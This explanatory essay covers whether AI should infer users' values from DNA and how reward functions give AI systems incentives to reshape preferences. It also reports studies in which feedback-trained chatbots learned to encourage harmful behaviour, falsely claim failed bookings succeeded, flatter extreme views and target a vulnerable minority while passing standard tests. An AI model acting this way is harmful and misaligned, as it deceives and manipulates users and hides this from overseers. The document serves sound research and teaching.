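| Number of independent systems | Typical shift in the average, in points | Voters who change sides, on balance |
|---|---|---|
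| 1 | 1 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 80,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 16,000 |
| 10 million, one for each voter | 0.0003 | 50 |

In every row, each voter's own preference has moved by exactly one point, and only the public result differs. An assistant that learned from one of those voters would face the same amount of change whether the whole country used her system or only she did.

Science News raises the same concern about autocomplete, since one biased model used by many people could sway opinion across a population. Having four companies instead of one would halve the typical shift, but only if their models' leanings were unrelated. Companies that train on much the same text, or collect ratings from similar people, may well produce models that lean the same way, and four such models would shift opinion about as much as one.

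Few voters would have such a conversation. If 5% of them had one a month before the vote, all with chatbots arguing for yes, and 3.6 of the nine points remained on voting day, the average would rise by only 0.18 points, but about 29,000 people would change sides. If half of the chatbots argued for no and were equally persuasive, roughly as many people would switch in each direction and the vote would be a tie again.

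## Whether an AI should aim at inherited dispositions

If feeds and chatbots can change what people say they want, a designer might look for something in a person that these systems can't change, such as DNA. If a person's DNA showed what she was disposed to value, an AI system could use it as a fixed target or as a check on her stated preferences. Alignment researchers came close to this idea in 2022, in a dispute that began over how people acquire values.

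### The dispute over shard theory

In *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of online essays, Pope, Turner and colleagues argued that people learn their values through reward. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, summarized the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), using a friend's smile as an example. The smile activates the brain's reward system, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a "friendship shard", a learned influence on her decisions that becomes active in similar situations. In this theory, her values are a collection of such shards, which she learns through the fairly crude reward circuitry she is born with.

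The theory interested alignment researchers because companies also train AI systems with rewards. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Quintin Pope, describes the theory as focusing on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

Turner also argued that genes can't install most values directly. An inborn fear of death would need a circuit attached to the concept of death. But each child has to learn that concept, and it won't end up in the same neurons in every brain, so the genes would have no fixed place to attach the circuit.

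The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in October 2022 that this was close to a "blank slate" view of human nature. He listed studies that found political, moral and religious values to be heritable, and even tastes for particular foods. He added that heritability often rises with age, and that inherited differences appear throughout the brain, including the cortex, which Pope and Turner thought started out largely random. He thought these findings contradicted the theory.

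Pope and Turner replied that their theory is about how genes influence values. It predicts no particular level of heritability, although it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. One of them guessed that genes explain about half of the variance in a typical trait, values included, and conceded that they should have made their position clearer.

### What each argument establishes

Miller's main inference, that heritable traits are not learned from scratch, doesn't hold. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose view of the brain strongly influenced shard theory, gives two counterexamples in his essay *Heritability*. Genes build people's arms, but the number of arms a person has is barely heritable, because most of the differences come from accidents. Divorce is heritable even though no one is born with a circuit for it, because genes affect personality and looks, which in turn affect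 marriages.

Miller also replied to the argument about death, writing that genes never need to find anything in an adult brain because evolution keeps the variants that happen to work. That is true of evolution, but Turner was asking how a baby with those genes develops into an adult who fears death. In Miller's collected exchanges on the forum LessWrong, Turner accepts that evolution could favour genes that produce minds which care more about their own group. He denies only that genes can specify a circuit that fires if and only if a person is thinking about death.

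Shard theory's side also had a weak argument. It claimed that most of the brain must be learned because the human genome, with about 3 billion base pairs, can't list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. But short instructions can specify a large structure, as when one page of knitting instructions produces a blanket with 50,000 stitches. The genome's size limits how much independent detail it can supply, but it doesn't rule out a few thousand well-placed instructions that shape what people care about.

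Miller reasoned that if genes set up the reward system before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as children grow up. He cited a review that instead put the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. But a reward system that keeps working throughout life could produce this rise.

Suppose people inherit differences in how rewarding they find company, with a standard deviation of 1. Luck also makes each party they attend better or worse, with a standard deviation of 3. A person's liking for parties is the average of how rewarding she found all the parties she has been to. After one party, most of the variation in liking comes from luck, and the liking is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, heritable. After nine parties it is 50% heritable, and after 81 it is 90%. Heritability rises even though nobody in this example was born liking parties and the inherited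 differences stay the same throughout.

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that people try out different towns, jobs and friends, and gradually settle into the ways of thinking and living that their own reward systems favour. Those systems differ partly because of genes, so he concludes that the learned values are heritable. Elsewhere in the debate, he imagined a girl whose reward system inclines her to authoritarian ideas but who first encounters them as an adult and finds them appealing.

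This shows that learned values can be heritable, which is enough to answer Miller. It doesn't show that people's values develop this way, and Byrnes says he doesn't yet know what sort of reward system would incline anyone to authoritarianism. Also, if the party example runs for long enough, heritability climbs towards 100%, and twin studies of political attitudes haven't found such a climb among adults. Some experiences must therefore have lasting effects that later ones don't average out. Byrnes accepts a few such cases, including childhood phobias and regional accents, and party loyalty looks like another.

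He also believes that parents have little lasting effect on personality, outside cases such as abuse. One reason he gives is that a child might find defiant thoughts rewarding 3,000 times a day, while her parents praise her only a few times and can't see what she is thinking. His view fits politics less well, since adoptive parents still seemed to influence most of their children's political attitudes past age 30. His reasoning also offers little reassurance about AI, because an assistant can't see thoughts either but has many more chances than a parent to reward someone who consults it fifty times a day.

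Pope and Turner's reply also has a drawback. A theory that is equally compatible with heritabilities of 20% and 70% gains no support from either figure. If everyone had the same reward circuitry and learned in the same way, no value would be heritable except through traits such as looks and health. The theory must therefore include inherited differences in reward or in learning, and Miller was right to insist on them.

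Byrnes's account suggests that DNA would be a poor target for value learning. If he is right, genes give people a tendency to form certain opinions in certain surroundings, rather than opinions an AI system could find, and those surroundings now include the AI system.

### How well genes and relatives predict values

Miller also proposed ways for AI systems to use behaviour genetics that don't depend on whether shard theory is right. A system could estimate a user's values from a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of DNA differences. It could start from the values of the user's relatives. Or it could infer one value from another using genetic correlations, which measure the extent to which the same genes influence both.

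These are claims about prediction, so we can compare them with simply asking people what they prefer. If a piece of information correlates at r with a person's true preference, the remaining uncertainty is √(1 − r²) standard deviations, compared with 1 when we have no information. The last column shows how often we would correctly pick which of two strangers supports a policy more using that information, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

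| Information | Variance explained | Remaining uncertainty | Picks the right stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Polygenic score explaining 5% | 5% | 0.97 | 57% |
| Answer from an identical twin, correlated at 0.60 | 36% | 0.80 | 70% |
| Perfect genetic predictor, at 40% heritability | 40% | 0.77 | 72% |
| Questionnaire correlated at 0.80 with the true preference | 64% | 0.60 | 80% |

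Even a perfect genetic predictor would do worse than the questionnaire, and nobody has one. The best polygenic scores for behaviour predict cognitive and educational traits. In *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities*, they explain at most 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities, 14% in years of schooling and 18% in school achievement. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) needed data on 3 million people to reach the schooling figure, which they report in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*. A newer score in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* explains 16.4% of the variance in a test of fluid intelligence.

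Scores for values are much further behind. Miller accepted in 2022 that there were no good genome-wide studies of political, religious and moral values yet, though he expected them to follow. Common DNA differences account for 6% or 7% of the variation in chills from art and music, and that is the most that any score built by adding up those differences could explain.

Researchers can also use a polygenic score built for one trait to predict another. In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) found that these scores significantly predicted political beliefs in over 300 biological and adoptive families. According to PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism*, the scores also helped predict which of two siblings was more liberal.

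A significant prediction of differences between siblings is scientifically interesting because siblings grow up in the same home, but it can still be very weak. Suppose a score explains 14% of the variance in schooling, a correlation of 0.37, and schooling correlates at 0.30 with liberalism. If the score is connected with politics only through schooling, it correlates with liberalism at 0.37 × 0.30, or 0.11, and explains about 1% of the variance. Someone using it to guess which of two strangers is more liberal would be right 54% of the time.

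Larger samples should improve the scores, but perhaps not by much. Byrnes argues that for personality, most of the missing heritability comes from combinations of genes, and the usual scores only add up each gene's separate effect. Combinations may matter less for politics. If they mattered a great deal, fraternal twins should be less than half as alike as identical twins, but in the Virginia survey their conservatism scores were about two thirds as alike. The similarity between their parents could be hiding part of the effect, though.

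The 5% score adds little to what people say about themselves. The questionnaire in the table leaves 0.60 standard deviations of uncertainty. Adding the score reduces this to 0.594, and adding the perfect genetic predictor instead reduces it to 0.54. Asking a second, equally good set of questions reduces it to 0.47, provided the errors in the two sets are unrelated. The score doesn't help much with new users either. It leaves 0.97, while even a measure as unreliable as the lottery tasks used to study risk-taking, with a reliability of 0.25, would leave 0.87.

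A close enough relative's views predict a user's views better than current DNA scores do. But few people have an identical twin, and knowing the views of a brother or sister whose views correlate with the user's at 0.40 still leaves 92% of the uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation. For a first cousin, assuming additive heritability of 40% and no shared upbringing, the correlation is 0.05 and 99.9% of the uncertainty remains.

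Miller suggested that a 40-year-old with children might in some ways resemble her parents at 40 more than herself at 20, but genes didn't help to explain changes in ideology in the Danish twin panel. Her parents' answers at 40 would also be decades out of date. An assistant that relied on them would miss the change in American opinion on same-sex marriage, one of the largest in recent times.

Genetic correlations add even less. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, found that political personality shares some of its genetic influences with trust and altruism. If two values are each 40% heritable and have a genetic correlation of 0.5, genes produce a correlation of only 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, between them. With that correlation alone, knowing one value leaves 98% of the uncertainty about the other. A system can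 instead infer one value from another using their ordinary correlation, whatever its cause. In the German project, the link between concern for others and the care and fairness foundations seemed to be entirely environmental, so a system that used only genetic correlations would have missed it.

The loss of privacy is out of proportion to these gains. Miller expected AI companies to ask for genomes in their standard terms, or to offer discounts to users who shared them. A user cannot change her genome if it leaks, as she could a password. It also reveals her risks of disease and information about her siblings and children, who may not have agreed to share it.

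### Would a gap reveal manipulation?

Miller's last suggestion was more philosophical. If an AI system found a large mismatch between the values that a person's genes and family predict and the values she states, what should it conclude? He mentioned two possibilities. She might have overcome her inherited inclinations through education and reflection, or a lifetime of propaganda might have alienated her from them. He left open which values the system should then follow. The argument for following the inherited ones would go something like this:

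1. A person's genes and her relatives' values predict what she would value.
2. Her stated values are far from the prediction.
3. So something other than her inherited dispositions has shaped them.
4. That influence may well have been manipulation.
5. Values that come from manipulation are less authentically hers.
6. So the system should trust her statements less and the prediction more.

The first step is true only in a weak sense, because a genetic prediction for one woman is the average for people with similar DNA. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer also warns against treating heritability as a biological constant, so even a perfect predictor might need refitting when society changes.

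The third step is true of everyone, including people with no gap. Many other influences also affected someone who matches her prediction exactly, but they happened to cancel out.

That makes the fourth step unlikely to work. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have been manipulated, and all 10 end up more than one standard deviation from their predicted values. Even with the perfect genetic predictor, about 195 of the other 990 would be just as far away for reasons other than manipulation. Only about one flagged person in 20 would have been manipulated, or about one in 30 with the 5% score. Random error in what people say about their values would lower both proportions.

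The test would also miss a lot of manipulation. If a campaign shifts everyone's opinion by the same amount and the company then refits its predictor, the predictions shift too and no gap appears. Suppose a woman with a genetic leaning to the right has become a moderate after years of arguing with her friends. A flattering chatbot that nudges her back to the right would close the gap, so the system would count her as more authentic after the manipulation.

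The prediction can also reflect how a society treats people with certain genes. Byrnes repeats a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks about a society that despises red-haired children. Families neglect them, other children bully them, and they do badly on IQ tests, so the genes for red hair look like genes for low IQ. The same would happen with values. Red-haired adults in that society would probably distrust strangers, and a polygenic score would predict distrust from their DNA. If one red-haired girl grew up in a kinder town and learned to trust people, the system would find a gap between her predicted and actual values, and might treat the distrust that bullying caused in other red-haired people as her true self.

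Real polygenic scores also reflect people's surroundings. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* examined 1,095 children and both their parents. Children whose polygenic score for education was one standard deviation higher did 0.34 standard deviations better at school at 16. Adjusting for the parents' scores reduced this to 0.22, so about a third of the apparent genetic effect was due to things such as the home the parents provided or their similarity to each other. This matters a great deal if the aim is to separate a person's inherited dispositions from her upbringing, though King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reasonably argues that it doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict.

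The size of a normal gap probably varies between people too. Schwabe and colleagues found that experiences outside the family affected political attitudes more in people with a genetic tendency towards conservatism than in those with a tendency towards liberalism. A single cut-off would therefore flag more people in the first group, even if they had been manipulated no more than the second.

Even if the system got all of this right and found a woman whose values came from manipulation, it wouldn't follow that it should move her toward her inherited prediction, which may be no closer than her current values to what she would otherwise have wanted. Miller's own list of heritable traits includes alcoholism, violent crime and juvenile delinquency. A man with a strong inherited risk of alcoholism who has been sober for 20 years is far from his genetic prediction, and nobody should want his assistant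 to move him closer to it.

People also depart from their temperament for good reasons. Someone who is naturally suspicious may work with refugees for ten years, decide that her suspicion was unfair, and vote accordingly. Her new view rests on more evidence than her old one. Which kinds of change an AI system should accept is a larger question, but distance from a genetic average doesn't help answer it.

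There is a good argument for using inherited dispositions even if they aren't a person's authentic values. Everything else an assistant learns about its user, including her choices, ratings and conversations, could be a product of its own influence, but her DNA could not. This might make a weak genetic prediction of her preferences more useful as a reference point than an accurate measure the assistant can corrupt, particularly if the assistant responds to a mismatch only by asking her what has changed. If Byrnes is right that people tend to settle into whatever suits their reward systems, someone whose preferences are far from the prediction might also be more likely to regret where she has ended up.

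A system does need some evidence from outside its own influence, but DNA is a poor source of it. Although the assistant can't alter people's genes, it can change how those genes relate to their opinions. If a company refitted its predictor on people who already use the assistant, its predictions would reflect the assistant's influence.

A record of the user's values from before she had the assistant is as safe from its influence as a DNA score, and much more accurate. In the Dutch panel, the true stability of people's values over twelve years was about 0.80, so an accurate record from twelve years earlier would leave 0.60 standard deviations of uncertainty, compared with 0.97 or more for the DNA scores. To find out whether an assistant is shifting the values of its users as a group, a company could randomly give some people access later than others and compare the two groups' average values.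 DNA scores would make that comparison only slightly more precise.

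## What a learner is rewarded for when it can change its target

A company can shift its users' values without wanting to, because its training method may reward an assistant for doing so. Carroll and colleagues continue the story of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. They suppose the company trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing Alice's worries about her health produced more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, and she goes back to fast food without guilt. She really is satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

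### Preferences that an action can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves from its current state to a new one, and the system receives a reward. Training searches for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward over a number of steps, known as the horizon. The reward function, which scores each action in each state, never changes.

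Carroll and colleagues drop that last condition. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five components:

- **S**, the possible states of the outside world, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
- **Θ**, the cognitive states that a person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
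- **A**, the system's possible actions. For most purposes, one of them has to be doing nothing.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)**, the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′, if the world was in s and the person in θ.
- **Rθ(s, a, s′)**, a separate reward function for each θ. It gives the score that a person in θ would assign to taking action a in state s and ending up in s′.

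T includes θ′, so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each θ also has its own reward function, so a person can evaluate what would happen to her in another frame of mind. For example, a woman who is giving up smoking can say on Monday that she doesn't want a cigarette on Friday night, although she knows she will want one then.

The cognitive state θ includes beliefs as well as preferences because current methods of learning from feedback can't separate the two. The model therefore covers more than changes in preferences. If a chatbot lies to a user and she rates it more highly as a result, her θ has changed, though her preferences may be the same.

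### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it shows them, he becomes a believer. If it does nothing, he stays as he was or returns to his original views. His score for each action depends on whether he judges it as a believer or with his original views.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
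|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's changed preferences | −100 | +100 |

The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, so by his scores the best policy is never to show them. The believer wants to see them even if he stops believing, so by his scores the best policy is always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Collecting more data about Bob wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the example already assumes we know both sets of preferences perfectly.

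Suppose the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at each step, using whatever preferences he has at the time.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points because the original Bob judges it. The believer judges all the later ones and gives each of them 100. Influence therefore pays from the third step. (An appendix to the paper lists Bob's case among those where influence is optimal at every horizon, but with these scores it isn't optimal for one or two steps.)

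Adding up the scores this way gives both the earlier and the later Bob a reason to exaggerate, which Carroll and colleagues compare to strategic voting. A defender of the method might say that if Bob dreads spending years as a conspiracy theorist, he should lower his score for the first step to −10,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own scores to outvote his earlier self, and neither would have a reason to stop. The reply is a good one because the method doesn't establish that a point from the earlier Bob is worth the same as a point from the later one.

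Adding up scores in this way can produce a result that every version of the person opposes. The paper gives only numbers for such a case, so this example adds a story in which flattery makes a user named Priya a more generous rater. In her ordinary mood, she gives a plain answer 5 points and a flattering one 0. After a flattering answer, she gives a plain answer 25 and another flattering one 20. She prefers plain answers in both moods. But ten plain answers earn only 50 points, whereas nine flattering answers followed by a plain one earn 0 + 8 × 20 + 25, or 185, so the system would flatter her until the last step.

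Programmers could more simply treat Bob's frame of mind as part of the state and use one reward function that takes it into account, but someone would still have to decide whose evaluation that function uses. If it always uses the evaluation Bob holds at each moment, the sum is the same as before, and the system still turns him into a believer.

The scores alone can't settle the matter either. Suppose Diana is lying on the sofa and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she scores them at +100 and −100. These are the same scores as Bob's, but many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of the conspiracy theories. Any rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike, so anyone who holds both opinions will think it gets at least one of them wrong.

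### Influence compared with what?

People's preferences change even without AI, so measuring a system's influence requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the natural evolution of preferences, which is how a person's θ would have developed if the system had always done nothing. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probability of any course θ could take, so that P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) differs from P(θ₀, θ₁, … | πnoop), where πnoop is the policy of doing nothing.

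An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose a news app earns reward only for loading quickly, so it favours short items, and its readers lose patience with long ones. If every best policy has that side effect, the objective creates an influence incentive. Such influence isn't necessarily bad, since a good maths tutor also changes how pupils feel about maths.

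It is often unclear what doing nothing would mean. A feed, for example, has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The choice affects the result, because a company that defines its current algorithm as inaction will find that the algorithm has no influence.

### Fixing the target at the start

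An obvious way to stop a system from changing its target is to record the person's preferences at the start and use that record permanently. The system then gets no reward for changing the person's preferences later. This works for the original Bob, and the system never shows him a conspiracy theory.

But suppose Bob was already a believer when the company recorded his preferences. The best policy is now to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he loses his belief one day, the system will work to restore it, even though he would then rate this −100. Collecting his preferences again every year might not prevent this lock-in, because he will ask for the same thing if he is still a believer.

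Carroll and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user named Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The company trains the chatbot to score well by those preferences over long conversations. The chatbot may then encourage the unhealthy patterns, although Charlie would eventually have questioned them.

A system can also cause lock-in by preventing experiences that would change a person's preferences. In a cooking game, a robot helps a player who enjoys delivering soups and doesn't care for handling onions, but who would come to enjoy any task she did often. A robot that serves her initial preferences has a reason to keep her from putting onions in a pot, because she might come to like it. A robot that serves whatever preferences she has at the time has a reason to get her to like handling onions, because each soup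 takes three onions but only one delivery, which would give her more to enjoy. That robot might block the plates until she gives up and carries onions.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also lead them to abandon those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to do so. But if he becomes a poet, he will hate the life and assign a reward of −10 to every further step.

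By Derek's initial preferences, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one. The assistant isn't rewarded for changing what he wants, but he can achieve his ambition only by living a life that will change it. The assistant then keeps urging him to write poems because it still follows his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the numbers could make his misery as large as we like, since the assistant ignores his later scores.

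### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob's case suggests a different remedy, a short planning horizon, because a system that looked only one or two steps ahead would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem about the risk of long horizons for situations where nothing happens by chance, the person has one of two possible sets of preferences, and the system can permanently change one to the other. Each step is scored by the preferences the person has at that step. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without influencing the person, then every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough.

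The reason is that the learner loses reward once, when it changes someone, but gains reward at every later step, so even a tiny gain per step eventually outweighs the loss. If the believing Bob gave only 11 points per step, against the original Bob's 10 for being left alone, influencing him would produce a higher total reward from the 112th step. An assistant that adds up daily satisfaction over a year would reach that point well before the year ended.

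Short horizons are also a problem, because they hide the later losses from influence. Suppose an ordinary headline earns a news feed 2 points and an exaggerated one earns 3. After one exaggerated headline, the reader trusts the feed less, and everything it shows her earns only 1. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the paper's clickbait example.

With a horizon of one step, the feed should choose the exaggerated headline, for 3 points against 2. With a horizon of three, exaggerating at once earns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, while two ordinary headlines followed by an exaggerated one earn 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. A feed that looks further ahead serves its reader better, at least until the final step. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But the same change could make other kinds of influence possible. For example, a system that looks a month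 ahead, unlike one that looks one step ahead, can discover that three weeks of well-timed videos would form a habit.

A system's planning horizon isn't always obvious from its design. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. It seemed to have a horizon of one because it made one choice at a time, but it learned to predict from earlier sessions, so its predictions reflected what it tended to show next. Each time the company retrained it on new sessions, its predictions would reflect its improved choices. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning the whole session in advance. Real recommenders make poorer predictions and their viewers keep changing, so nobody knows how close they come to that policy.

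### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

If no horizon is safe, designers have to choose more carefully whose evaluation the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Similar training method | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time | Makes people easier to satisfy, and turns Bob into a believer |
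| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | RLHF, when people judge a whole clip or answer after seeing it | Ignores all earlier objections, so it pays to manipulate Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Learning a reward model once, then training a chatbot on long conversations with it | Causes lock-in, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
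| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had at each moment without the system | Some experimental recommenders | Can't help people improve on how they would have developed, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave the natural evolution unchanged | None, since the paper proposes it | Rules out good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
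| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Most recommenders in use, and RLHF on single replies | Produces clickbait and flattery, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Methods that try to correct people's choices for known biases | Someone has to pick, and the system may push the person away from the preferences picked |
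| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have, all of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | None, since the paper proposes it | Often permits only inaction, as with Bob and Diana |

"UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", and "Pareto" means that no other permitted policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. The criterion allows some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But such agreement is rare in the paper's examples, and an action is forbidden if even one version of the person objects to it.

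The matches with familiar training methods are loose. RLHF appears twice because its match depends on what we count as a step. If each word is a step, the rater's opinion can develop while she reads, and she judges the whole answer by what she thinks at the end. If each answer is a step, the system looks just one step ahead.

The matches also rely on three assumptions: the system can tell what frame of mind each person is in, people in the same frame of mind change in the same way, and training covered all the relevant cases. Without those assumptions, the learned scores mix many people at many moments, like the pooled gap of 0 that described neither half of a user's year. Optimising this mixture makes it the privileged reward, though nobody chose it. Carroll and colleagues see no reason to expect it to strike the right balance, and conclude that the matches in the table are, if anything,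 generous to current methods.

The incentive also depends on who provides the feedback. When a company pays people to compare answers, the system is rewarded for influencing those raters, for example by sounding authoritative or hiding a mistake. This affects users indirectly, because they receive a chatbot with habits that worked on the raters. When a company trains on its users' own ratings, the system is rewarded for changing the people whose preferences it is supposed to serve.

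### What trained systems have done

An incentive in a model doesn't guarantee that training will find the behaviour it rewards. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose preferences shifted with what they saw. A recommender trained with full knowledge of these users scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences they had by the time they saw each item, but −0.08 when judged by the preferences they started with.

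The users had come to like recommendations that they would initially have found worthless. A recommender that had to learn from a simulation how users change produced a similar result, scoring 6.40 by the users' later preferences and −1.24 by their initial ones. This was avoidable, because a version that the researchers penalised for shifting preferences scored 5.28 and 6.21 respectively. A company that looked only at current satisfaction would have chosen the unpenalised version.

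The experiment shows that a system can learn through ordinary training to find and use changes in its users when such changes are possible, even without being instructed to. It can't show that real viewers are as easy to influence, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would change.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, turned to chatbots. Companies have a commercial reason to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which cost nothing to collect. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and let it talk to users played by other language models. They trained it on the conversations that these users rated especially well or badly, let the new version talk to more users, and repeated the process. They tried four situations:

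- **Therapy.** Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, gave good ratings when the chatbot supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The chatbot's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and gave poor ratings when it admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
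- **Politics.** The chatbot already tended to agree with users' political opinions. It learned to agree strongly, however extreme they were.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had behaved well in nearly all situations, except some about advice. No conversation had more than two turns, so the behaviours didn't require a long horizon.

Only the advice situation comes close to changing what someone wants. In the therapy and politics situations, the chatbot catered to a desire or opinion the user already had, and in the booking situation it created a false belief. All four count as gaming the feedback, but the other three are weak evidence that training leads a chatbot to reshape preferences. Williams and colleagues also concede that the advice situation is unrealistic, since it assumes people who take up a harmful habit will thank the chatbot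 for it.

The result was more worrying when only some users in the therapy situation rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot could read background notes that hinted at who they were, for instance by mentioning that they depended heavily on it. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice.

Even if only 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that can identify them can gain by encouraging them. Suppose it gains one point for encouraging a vulnerable user and loses one for encouraging anyone else. If it can't tell them apart, encouraging 100 users scores 2 − 98, or −96 points, so it does better to encourage no one. If it can tell them apart, it can encourage only the two vulnerable users and gain 2 points. A smaller minority would reduce this gain but not eliminate it. At a service with ten million users,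 2% is 200,000 people.

A company might not notice the manipulation, because the trained chatbots often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When Williams and colleagues asked the chatbots to reason in a hidden scratchpad, they mostly justified whatever training had rewarded and showed only some signs of deliberate strategy. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some situations but led to subtler manipulation in others.

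The obvious objection is that language models played all the users. Williams and colleagues answer that the result would hold even if only a small share of real people gave feedback of this kind, which seems likely enough. The background notes are a bigger weakness, because they practically labelled the vulnerable users. A real chatbot would have to identify those users from conversation, although one that remembers years of messages would have plenty of evidence.

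*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that language models could also learn manipulation by imitating their training text, which includes sources full of manipulative characters, such as novels. A manipulative reply from a commercial chatbot therefore doesn't show that training on feedback caused the manipulation. Williams and colleagues' experiment largely avoids this problem because it compares the same model before and after training on ratings.

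These systems are small by 2026 standards, and the evidence on newer ones comes from a different kind of study. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to pick persuasive replies and showed that optimisation can find what works on people as well as on simulations, though they were optimising for influence directly. The 2026 study of sycophancy found flattery in leading models. We would expect this if approval from raters or users had rewarded it, but the study didn't trace it to training. Neither study ran the direct test, which would be to train a chatbot on real users' approval and then check whether those users' preferences had changed.

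### Where malleability comes in

In the model, malleability is part of T, the rule for how a person's cognitive state responds to an action. Bob is as malleable as anyone could be, since one conspiracy theory always converts him. Suppose instead that each attempt works with probability p and otherwise leaves him unchanged. An attempt costs 110 points, because Bob gives −100 instead of +10. If it works, every remaining step brings in 100 instead of 10, a gain of 90. An attempt is therefore worthwhile when:

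p × 90 × (number of steps remaining) > 110

If p is 100%, two remaining steps are enough, as before. If p is 10%, it takes 13, and if p is 1%, it takes 123, or about four months at one step a day. If people are harder to influence, the incentive appears only at longer horizons, but it disappears at every horizon only if p is zero. Carroll and colleagues call that case "uninfluenceable", meaning that people's preferences develop the same way whatever the system does.

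Even when preferences can be changed, a system is rewarded for changing them only if the new ones are easier to satisfy. If Bob gave conspiracy theories only 5 points after coming to believe them, a system that maximized the sum of the scores he gave at each moment would leave his preferences alone, however long its horizon.

The change doesn't have to be permanent for the incentive to exist. Bob returns to his original views as soon as the system does nothing, but the system never has to stop. Low average malleability in a population also offers little reassurance if the system can identify which users are easier to influence.

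The model doesn't include heritability, and none of the five components, including T, can be calculated from heritability. Suppose opinions about a carbon tax are 20% heritable in one town and 80% heritable in another, and a chatbot's attempt to change them succeeds with one resident in ten in both towns. If the scores are also the same, the chatbot has the same incentive to change opinions in both towns.

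Genes could still make some people easier to influence than others, and those people would have a higher p. A system could take advantage of this without their DNA or a theory of why people differ. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned whom to target from which replies earned a thumbs-up.

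## Acceptable change and learning methods that allow for it

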